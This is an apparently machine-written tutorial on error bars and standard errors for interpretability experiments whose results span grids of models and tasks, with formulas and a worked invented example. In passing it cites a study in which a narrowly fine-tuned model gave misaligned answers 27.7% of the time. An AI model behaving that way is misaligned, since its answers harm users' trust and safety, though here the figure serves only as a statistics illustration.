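# Standard errors across many tasks and models in interpretability experiments

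## What does an error bar measure when results fill a grid of models and tasks?

An error bar is a line through a plotted value, or a number after a "±" sign, that shows a range around the value. Depending on what the author computed, the range describes either how widely the individual results vary or how precisely the author has estimated their average. On the same data, one of these ranges can be twenty times as wide as the other.

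Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks, often test one claim on several language models and many tasks. The results fill a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each task, and the published figure may reduce the grid to one average with one error bar. Several formulas exist for that bar, and their results can differ several-fold because each is based on a different assumption about what would change if someone repeated the study.

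### The experiments

A language model reads text in small pieces (tokens) and predicts the next one. Its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, and most interpretability experiments either read these numbers or change them. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on the activations to find out whether they carry some information, such as whether a sentence is true. In ablation, the researcher disables a component and measures how much worse the model performs. In activation steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to push the output in some direction. In circuit discovery, the researcher looks for the group of components that produce one behaviour; *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes this as inferring a graph of interactions among components from activations and ablations. Researchers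 also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature has a recognisable meaning.

Each of these produces a number for each model on each task, such as a probe's accuracy, a drop in performance, or a reconstruction error. The statistics are therefore much the same, so ablation can serve as the example for all of them.

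Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran an ablation study whose results fill such a grid. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each model in the study has between 48 and 1,200 of them. They wanted to know which heads a model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The two candidates were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, and function vector heads, whose activations compactly encode the task. They disabled the top-scoring heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, then compared the damage with that caused by disabling random heads.

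Function vector heads mattered more for accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. An average over all the models would hide that trend, whatever its error bar.

### How many observations are there?

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. The formula for an error bar needs one N, which could be the 22,800 scored answers for each ablation setting, the 228 combinations of model and task, the 19 tasks, or the 12 models.

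Error bars are hard to interpret here because the data form a hierarchy. Tokens belong to a response, and neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Responses belong to an item, which is one prompt or test example. Items belong to a task, which is one dataset used in the experiment, and items from the same task tend to share a format and a difficulty. Models belong to families that share a developer, training data or architecture. Seven of the 12 models here are sizes of Pythia, four are sizes of GPT-2 and one is a Llama 2. Tasks can also be related, and four of the 19 here are variations on tasks from an earlier collection.

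In a grid of models and tasks, every model is tested on every task, which statisticians call a crossed design. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which examines what language models can report about their own computation, has a similar layout, with nine models and three benchmark domains. It also pairs identical items across the real intervention and its controls. In a crossed design, an unusually easy task can raise all the models' results together.

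A cell of the grid is one model's result on one task, averaged over the items. A model mean is the average of one model's cells over all tasks, and the grand mean is the average of the model means.

None of this is specific to interpretability. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) argues that results in language processing research generally vary across runs, datasets and annotators, and that the usual analyses often neglect the hierarchical structure of this variation.

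### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Take N measurements, $x_1$ to $x_N$, with average $\bar{x}$. The standard deviation describes how far a typical measurement lies from the average:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The divisor is N − 1 because measurements lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean of the population, and the smaller divisor corrects for this. Collecting more data makes s a better estimate of the spread in the population but does not systematically make s smaller.

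The standard error concerns the average itself. Suppose someone drew a fresh sample of N measurements, averaged it, and did this over and over. The averages would differ from one another, and the standard error is the estimated standard deviation of those averages. If the measurements are independent and the population has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $N\sigma^2$, so their average has variance $N\sigma^2/N^2 = \sigma^2/N$. With s in place of the unknown $\sigma$, this gives

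$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many measurements halve it. This formula assumes the measurements are independent, so their variances add up to $N\sigma^2$. If the measurements tend to be high or low together, the variance of their sum is larger, and the formula gives an error bar that is too short.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

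$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot \mathrm{SE}$$

If one built such an interval from each of many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population mean. The multiplier t is 1.96 for large samples. If the population is roughly normal, it rises to 2.78 for five measurements and 3.18 for four, because s is a less reliable estimate in small samples. For the same reason, the common bar of one standard error either side of the mean is a 68% interval in large samples but, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, only a 58% interval with three measurements.

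In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, how many times "mango" appears in a list of ten words, each either "mango" or "peach". It answered correctly for 89.0% of 500 random lists. If each answer scores 1 or 0, the scores at that accuracy have a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. The standard error is 31 divided by √500, or 1.4 points, and the 95% interval is 89.0 ± 2.7.

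Ball and colleagues then changed the wording so that the list came before the question, and accuracy rose to 96.6%. With lists of 15 words, the same change raised it from 61.2% to 88.6%. The ±2.7 was calculated correctly, but it only measures how much accuracy would vary if someone drew 500 new lists and kept the wording. It doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether GPT-4 can count, because it leaves out variation in the wording. Ball and colleagues treat the usual interval as a lower bound on the margin of error whenever other sources of variation exist.

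A standard error requires repeating something, and sometimes the researcher has to choose what. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which deals with measurements that come from models, uses different prompt configurations as the repetitions, because running the same prompt again changes nothing if a model's answers are deterministic. Each configuration has its own wording of the instructions and order of answer options.

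The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a course note on machine learning, warns that papers are sometimes unclear about whether a bar shows the standard deviation of results under different conditions or a standard error from a finite test set. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that it reports the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Its bars therefore show how much results vary between runs. Standard error bars from the same three runs would be shorter by a factor of √3, about 1.7, and neither kind of bar would show how much results vary across models or tasks.

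### What the average is an estimate of

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity, in a stated population, that an estimate is meant to capture. One average can be an estimate of several estimands. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two for a model's score on a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

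NIST's statisticians worked with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy looked similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt{N}$ over question scores, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

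Researchers usually specify an experiment's estimand by labeling each factor (model, task, item, wording) as fixed or random. The claim covers only the tested levels of a fixed factor, whereas the tested levels of a random factor represent a larger population that the claim also covers. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on human reasoning, gives the example of a psychologist who tests people on a few syllogisms. The psychologist usually wants to draw conclusions about all syllogisms, so syllogisms are a random factor, as are people.

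Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim, so two researchers can label the same factor differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random because its conclusions are meant to cover all the items and wordings that someone might have drawn. It treats the model as fixed because people usually pick a model on purpose and do not mean to generalise to a population of models. That is sensible for someone choosing a model to grade essays, but less so for a paper whose title makes a claim about "language models".

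### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists have already had this argument about words. Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticized the habit in language research of testing people on a sample of words and then analyzing the results as though those words were the whole language.

Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter, who believes that nouns are easier, draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests participants on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another experimenter, who believes the opposite, draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Some words are easier than others, so a small sample of nouns can happen to be easier than a small sample of verbs, or the reverse. Both results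 may replicate with new participants as long as each experimenter keeps the same list, but they provide hardly any evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

Adding participants does not help and can make matters worse, because it shrinks the standard error for that particular list and makes an accident of word choice look like a firm finding. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, used simulated brain-imaging studies to compare the standard analysis with one that treats the stimuli as a random factor. With moderate variation among stimuli, effects relative to their uncertainty were on average 17% weaker in the second analysis with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% weaker with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. In earlier simulations by Forster and Dickinson, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the standard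 tests gave false positives at ten times the intended rate or more in extreme cases.

Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark from papers by Raaijmakers and colleagues. They argue that Clark's correction assumes experimenters draw their words randomly and independently, but in practice experimenters often match the words across conditions (for length or frequency, say) or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition. Careful matching removes much of the accidental difference between lists, and with it much of the bias. This is a good defence of a comparison between two conditions, but a weaker defence of a claim about the size of an effect across a whole population, since a well-matched list is still short.

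For an interpretability grid the worry applies twice over, because both the tasks and the models may be a small selection from something larger.

### A small invented grid

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formulas. A researcher tests four models, A to D, on the same five tasks. In each model, the researcher ablates a set of attention heads and records how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses than it does when random heads are ablated.

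| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| Model B | 17 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Model C | 13 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Model D | 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Grand mean | | | | | | 11 |

A cell would be 25 if the intact model got 80% of the items right, 76% with random heads ablated, and 51% with the chosen heads ablated. The losses are 4 and 29 points, and the cell holds the difference. A cell of −1 means that ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by one point less than ablating random ones. Random heads are a common control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for instance, compared the drop from switching off the top 2% of induction heads in each layer with the drop from switching off equally many random heads.

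Suppose the paper's abstract reports a loss of "11 points". The narrowest reading is that these four models lose 11 points on average on these five tasks. Model and task are then both fixed factors, and the remaining uncertainty comes from within the cells, mainly from the limited number of items in each. Researchers sometimes say explicitly that they mean only this. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study plan, specifies an average over three models and seven languages other than English, and describes it as a "finite-set summary" rather than an effect in any population.

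A wider claim is that these four models lose about 11 points on tasks of this kind. Task is then a random factor, and model is still fixed. Someone who already uses the four models needs this claim to know what to expect on a sixth task. To make it, the researcher has to say what "of this kind" means.

The widest claim is that language models in general lose about 11 points on such tasks, which treats both models and tasks as random factors. If only these five tasks mattered, one could keep them fixed and generalise over models alone. Interpretability papers often aim for claims as general as the widest one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field seeks general claims although it can only study particular models, and asks what a circuit in GPT-2 justifies saying about models outside the sample. It is also unclear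 whether "language models in general" is a well-defined population. Even if it is, the mean losses for the four models here are 20, 14, 8 and 2 points, so a fifth model could easily lose 20 points or none.

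## How uncertain is one model's average over many tasks?

Each cell in the grid is an average over items, so it has its own standard error. For example, the 25 points for model A on task 1 could be an average over 1,000 items. The model might get 300 of them right when the researcher ablates random heads but wrong when the researcher ablates the chosen heads, and 50 the other way round. If each of the 300 items scores 1, each of the 50 scores −1 and the other 650 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The standard error is then 0.54/√1,000, or 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the cell is 25 ± 3.3.

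*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for benchmark scores in general, assuming that the items are drawn at random from a much larger pool. The calculation also requires the items to be independent, and often they aren't.

### Items that come in groups

Reading tests usually ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM, a set of school maths problems, contains each problem in ten languages. Miller calls such groups clusters and corrects the standard error for them:

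$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}$$

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, and $d_i$ is the score on item i minus the average over all items. The sum includes each pair of items in the same cluster once. If both items in a pair score above average, or both below, the product of their d values is positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If items in a cluster always have the same score, the formula gives about the same standard error as treating each cluster as a single item.

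Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
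| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Almost any two items have something in common, so it isn't obvious how to cluster them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the choice depends on how the data were sampled (and, in an experiment, on how treatments were assigned), and that correlation within groups doesn't by itself justify clustering. DROP was built by picking passages and taking several questions with each, so the passage is the cluster.

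### Tokens from the same response

In interpretability the clusters can be much bigger. A response may contain hundreds of tokens, so recording the activations at each one soon produces thousands of vectors.

An experiment on R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, gives an idea of how similar the vectors from one response are. The researcher recorded the layer-10 activations at every token of the model's responses to 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and pooled them into a dataset of over 10,000 vectors. The researcher then trained a linear classifier to identify which of the 50 responses each token came from. Its accuracy on held-out tokens was over 90%, compared with 2% for guessing. This was high enough that the researcher worried about a mistake, but a random forest, another kind of classifier, still reached 65%.

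*Priors in Time* (2025) measured activations in two language models and found that they are correlated across token positions, and that the pattern changes along the text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes correlations over longer distances to latent features that persist, so that tokens far apart encode the same feature more often than they would by chance.

Counting related measurements as independent ones is called pseudoreplication. Its cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are k clusters of m measurements each, n = km in total, every measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two measurements in the same cluster have correlation r. The sum over one cluster then has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the single measurements plus $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Adding up the k clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

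$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in survey research. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative.

If a model gives 50 responses of 200 tokens each, and the quantity of interest has a correlation of 0.5 between tokens of the same response, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 10,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the correct standard error is about ten times the naive one. Longer responses would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of responses divided by the correlation, k/r = 50/0.5 = 100. The researcher needs more responses.

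Much weaker correlations also matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives design effects for r = 0.1 of 1.9 with clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 with clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

The simplest remedy is to average within each response first and then calculate $s/\sqrt{N}$ from the 50 response averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same idea to larger groups. Each of its clusters contains a prompt, its paraphrases and every response generated from them, and the paper computes each statistic within clusters before comparing clusters. For one of its measurements, treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. When an analysis in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent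 Homology* (2026) treated 64 overlapping subsamples of the same data as independent, p-values fell far below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The paper reports effect sizes from an analysis that doesn't count the subsamples separately.

### Splitting the data for a probe

Related data can distort a probe's measured accuracy as well as its error bar. Researchers usually measure accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

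Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict, from activations partway through a response, whether the final answer will be wrong. All tokens in a response have the same label, "right" or "wrong". If the researcher splits the tokens at random, every response has tokens in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn to recognise the 50 responses and their labels, which the experiment above suggests is easy, without learning anything about correctness. To prevent this, the researcher should split by group, assigning each whole response to one of the five parts.

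Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, retracted a result for this reason. The study tested whether a probe can predict from a model's activations which of two replies a person preferred. The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe, but had tested it on rows derived from the same pairs of replies as its training data. Splitting the data by pair, along with some other corrections, lowered the accuracy to 61.5%. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used a control to detect a similar problem. A probe distinguished almost perfectly between two models fine-tuned on random, unrelated data, because the training and test sets contained near-identical vectors.

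Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples with opposite labels. Under a random split, a test example was often a near-copy of a training example with the other label, and accuracy was 24%, well below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

Splitting by group only prevents leakage between the training and test sets. The probe may still overfit to the peculiarities of a few responses, and its accuracy still needs an error bar calculated over responses.

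### Few items, few clusters

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent measurements is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how many measurements are enough. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, simulated 200 sets of right and wrong answers for each value at four sample sizes from 3 to 100, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed items, also did worse with fewer items.

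The failure is plainest when a model gets every item right. Its scores then have no spread, so the standard interval has zero width. For right-or-wrong scores Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $\hat{\theta}$ on N items and z = 1.96 is

$$\frac{\hat{\theta}+\frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat{\theta}(1-\hat{\theta})+z^2}$$

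or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. For 20 right answers out of 20, both have a lower end of 84%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, never covers too little but tends to be wider than necessary.

The problem is worse when items are clustered. In simulations with few clustered items, neither the ordinary interval nor one based on Miller's clustered formula reached its stated coverage. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model did so across sample sizes. It gives each cluster its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy, and estimates how much the clusters vary. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level when the simulated accuracies came from a different distribution than the model assumes.

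Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a wider set of simulations for samples under 100 and reached similar conclusions. The Wilson interval did well for right-or-wrong scores, while nearly all kinds of bootstrap gave overconfident intervals. For paired right-or-wrong scores, such as those used to compute each ablation cell, Bonett and Price's adjusted interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method.

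The bootstrap can handle clustered data by resampling whole clusters, but it too needs enough clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this method on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its maths templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With 10 templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from 12 code repositories, the same method covered the true score 53% of the time with problems from two repositories and never with problems from one, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ.

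Qiu estimates the correlation within sources from other data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten variants of each template and r = 0.74, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), about 2.8. This raises the ordinary standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured, and coverage returned to between 93% and 98%. However, the correlation has to come from similar data. Between repositories in SWE-bench Verified, it was typically below 0.04 and differed from one system to another.

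### From five tasks to one mean

The mean over tasks raises the same difficulty, since a task is a cluster of items and model A has only five. Its cells are 25, 21, 20, 19 and 15, with a mean of 20. The deviations from the mean are 5, 1, 0, −1 and −5, and their squares add up to 52. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 13, so the standard deviation is 3.61, and the within-model standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_A = \frac{3.61}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.61$$

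With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The interval is 20 ± 4.5, or 15.5 to 24.5.

Model D has cells of 5, 5, 2, −1 and −1. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3, and the standard error is 3/√5 = 1.34. Its interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7. On tasks of this kind, then, the chosen heads might matter no more to model D than random heads do. They may still matter on task 1, where the loss is 5 points and a test on enough items could establish it firmly. (Model B has the same standard error as D, and model C the same as A.)

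The t interval is exact only if the losses are normally distributed across tasks, and five tasks are too few to check that. Bowyer and colleagues found t intervals too wide to be useful for comparing two models on a few right-or-wrong scores, but that objection is weaker here because each cell averages 1,000 items. The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper is stricter and prints no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

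The calculation for model A did not use the cells' own standard errors of about 1.7 points. It doesn't need them, because the spread of the cells already contains that noise. Write the result on task t as $y_t = \tau_t + e_t$, where $\tau_t$ is the loss that the researcher would find with unlimited items and $e_t$ is the error from having only some. If the errors are independent of the true losses and of one another, then

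$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t) = \mathrm{Var}(\tau_t) + \mathrm{Var}(e_t)$$

The observed variance of 13 estimates the sum of two parts, the variance from item noise and the variance from true differences between tasks. If every cell has a standard error of 1.7, item noise accounts for about 2.9 (1.7²) and true differences between tasks for about 10.1. Adding item noise to the observed variance would count it twice.

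For a claim about these five tasks only, item noise is the only source of uncertainty, and the standard error of the mean is √(2.9/5) = 0.76. Pooling all 5,000 items and ignoring the tasks gives roughly the same value. Bowyer and colleagues object to such pooling for large benchmarks made up of many small subtasks, because items from different subtasks do not come from one common distribution. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, 0.76 is less than half the correct standard error.

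Applying Miller's formula to the 5,000 items, with tasks as the clusters, gives a standard error of √52/5 = 1.44. This is too small by a factor of √(4/5) because the formula doesn't correct for a small number of clusters. With the multiplier 1.96, the interval becomes 20 ± 2.8 instead of 20 ± 4.5, and if losses are normally distributed across tasks, it would contain the true mean about 85% of the time. *GYROval*, citing Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this type of formula.

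### Weighting and grouping tasks

So far each task has counted equally. Suppose instead that task 1 has 6,000 items, the others have 1,000 each, and the researcher averages over all 10,000 items. Task 1 then gets 60% of the weight, and model A's mean rises from 20 to 22.5. This mean is the expected result for a random item from the pool, and the pool's composition may mostly reflect which dataset was easy to build. If the claim is about tasks, equal weights are the natural choice.

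Equal weighting can be a poor choice when one task is very small, because that task adds a lot of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that averaging a benchmark of 10,000 questions with one of 100 probably gives a worse comparison of two models than using the large one alone. Wang proposes dividing the difference between the models on each benchmark by its standard error, then weighting the results equally by default, since different benchmarks may measure different abilities.

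The most precise estimate of a mean loss weights each cell by one over its total variance, which includes the true differences between tasks as well as sampling error. In the invented example, that variance is 10.1 + 2.9 = 13 for a task with 1,000 items and 10.1 + 29 = 39 for one with 100, so the larger task gets three times the weight, even though it has ten times as many items. When the tasks have broadly similar numbers of items, equal weights lose very little precision.

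Equal weighting is harder to defend when several tasks derive from one source, as with translations of one dataset or the task variations in Yin and Steinhardt's grid. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 are two versions of the same dataset. A researcher who wants to generalise to new datasets should average the two first, which leaves model A with four values: 23, 20, 19 and 15. Their mean is 19.25 and the standard error is 1.65, almost the same as before. But with only 3 degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises to 3.18 and the interval widens from ±4.5 to ±5.3. If all five tasks came from one source, the researcher would have a single value and could not calculate a standard error for generalising to other sources.

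Shared sources can be easy to overlook. GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty versions all derive from the same 100 questions, though someone could mistake them for three separate tasks. Qiu at first split pilot data from test data within each version, so most of the original questions in the pilot data also appeared in the test data through another version. Qiu then split by original question and advises the same for any benchmark built by altering a set of seed items.

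### Noise from items and noise from answers

Item noise has two parts. Another sample of items would have given a different score, and so might another set of answers to the same items, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{items}}(\text{expected score}) + \mathrm{E}_{\text{items}}[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{answers}}(\text{score})]$$

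The standard deviation across repeated runs of the whole benchmark measures only the noise in the model's answers, because every run uses the same items. Wang considers this inappropriate unless those particular items are the only ones that matter.

Averaging K answers per item divides the second term by K and doesn't change the first. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of getting an item right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Two answers per item reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The standard error should still be calculated from the item averages, because pooling all the answers would be pseudoreplication again.

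The item averages still contain 1/K of the answer noise, so when K is small, one has to subtract that share to isolate the noise from items. Wang left out this correction in a test with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The estimated item noise in the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Which term is larger depends on whether the estimate is for one model or for the difference between two. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website for Wang's project, gives a typical standard error of 2.2 points for one model on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.8 points for the part due to the choice of items, which therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variance. For the difference between two models on the same items, the other term is larger, because the same items tend to be hard for both models. Neither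 standard error accounts for clustering, although the problems come from only 12 repositories.

Many interpretability measurements have no answer noise. A probe reads activations from a fixed text, and an ablation study can record the probability that the model assigns to the correct token instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends using such probabilities wherever possible. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. In the example above, with right-or-wrong questions, a temperature of zero turns every chance of success above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. This triples the variance due to items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

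For model A's mean over tasks, the items contribute 2.9 of the variance of 13, and that 2.9 includes both kinds of noise. Unlimited items and answers would remove it, lowering the standard error from 1.61 to √(10.1/5) = 1.42. Using twenty tasks with the same spread as these five would instead lower the standard error to 0.81.

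## What changes when results are averaged within each model first?

Model A's mean of 20 has a standard error of 1.61, which reflects the fact that the researcher might have picked other tasks. The grand mean of 11 averages over models as well as tasks, so it has more sources of uncertainty. There are several ways to calculate its standard error.

| What varies in a repetition | Calculated from | Standard error | 95% interval |
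|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | The error of each cell | 0.22 | 10.6 to 11.4 |
| Tasks | Five task averages | 1.41 | 7.1 to 14.9 |
| Models | Four model means | 3.87 | −1.3 to 23.3 |
| Every cell, independently | All 20 cells (pooled) | 1.68 | 7.5 to 14.5 |

The pooled standard error would be right if the researcher had tested 20 different models, each on a different task. For a grid of four models and five tasks, it doesn't fit any claim the researcher is likely to make.

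### The same models on the same tasks

Suppose the claim is only that these four models lose 11 points on average on these five tasks. A repetition would then use the same models and tasks with new items. If each cell has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent between cells, the sum of the 20 cells has a variance of 20, and

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}} = \frac{\sqrt{20 \times 1^2}}{20} = 0.22$$

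A cell like model A's on task 1 needs about 2,900 items for a standard error of 1 point. With 1,000 items, its standard error is 1.7 points. If every cell had that standard error, the standard error of the grand mean would be 0.38 points.

The errors may not be independent, because all four models are tested on the same items. If the sample for task 1 happens to contain many prompts on which the chosen heads matter, all four cells in that column will be too high. In the extreme case where the four errors on each task are identical, averaging over models doesn't reduce them, and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. To allow for this, the researcher can average each item's score over the four models before calculating the error for each task.

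Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calculate this kind of interval for VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks. They resample the test images within each task and keep the models and tasks fixed. Using simulated answers that match the published accuracies, they get an 83.4% interval of 67.8% to 68.1% for the top model's average of 68.0%. They chose the 83.4% level so that two models' intervals just touch when the difference between the models reaches significance at the 5% level. Someone who needs a model for those 19 tasks can rely on this interval, but it's far too narrow for predicting the average over 19 new ones.

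### The same models on new tasks

Now suppose the claim is that these four models lose about 11 points on tasks of this kind. Another researcher would draw five other tasks and test all four models on each. The tasks are therefore the independent units, and the right first step is to average over the models within each task. This gives 15, 13, 11, 9 and 7. The deviations from 11 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, their squares add up to 40, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10. The standard error is

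$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{10}{5}} = 1.41$$

and with the multiplier 2.78 for five values, the interval is 11 ± 3.9.

Differences between the models have no effect on this calculation. If model A lost 10 points more on every task and model D lost 10 points fewer, the five task averages would stay the same. This is appropriate because a repetition of the experiment would use the same four models.

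Gaps as large as the one between 0.22 and 1.41 occur in real data. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four language models on the same reading questions in several languages, which correspond to tasks here. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of between 5 and 12 points across languages. Within one language, the noise from the choice of questions and from randomness in the answers was typically about 1 point. Averaging a model's scores over all the languages divides both figures by the square root of the number of languages, so their ratio stays the same. For a claim about languages in general, an error bar that leaves out the choice of languages would be roughly 4 to 15 times too short, depending on the model.

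A study of a single model can only make the kinds of claims discussed so far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses one model with 14 billion parameters in all its experiments. After narrow fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. That interval does not include variation between models.

### New models on the same tasks

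For a claim about models in general, a repetition would use four other models. Each tested model then counts as one observation, and the observations are the four model means: 20, 14, 8 and 2. The deviations from 11 are 9, 3, −3 and −9. Their squares add up to 180, dividing by 3 gives a variance of 60, and the standard deviation is 7.75. The across-model standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{models}} = \frac{7.75}{\sqrt{4}} = 3.87$$

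With four values the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is 11 ± 12.3. It includes zero, although all four models have a positive mean loss. (The formula also assumes that the four models are an independent sample from some population, which is often doubtful.)

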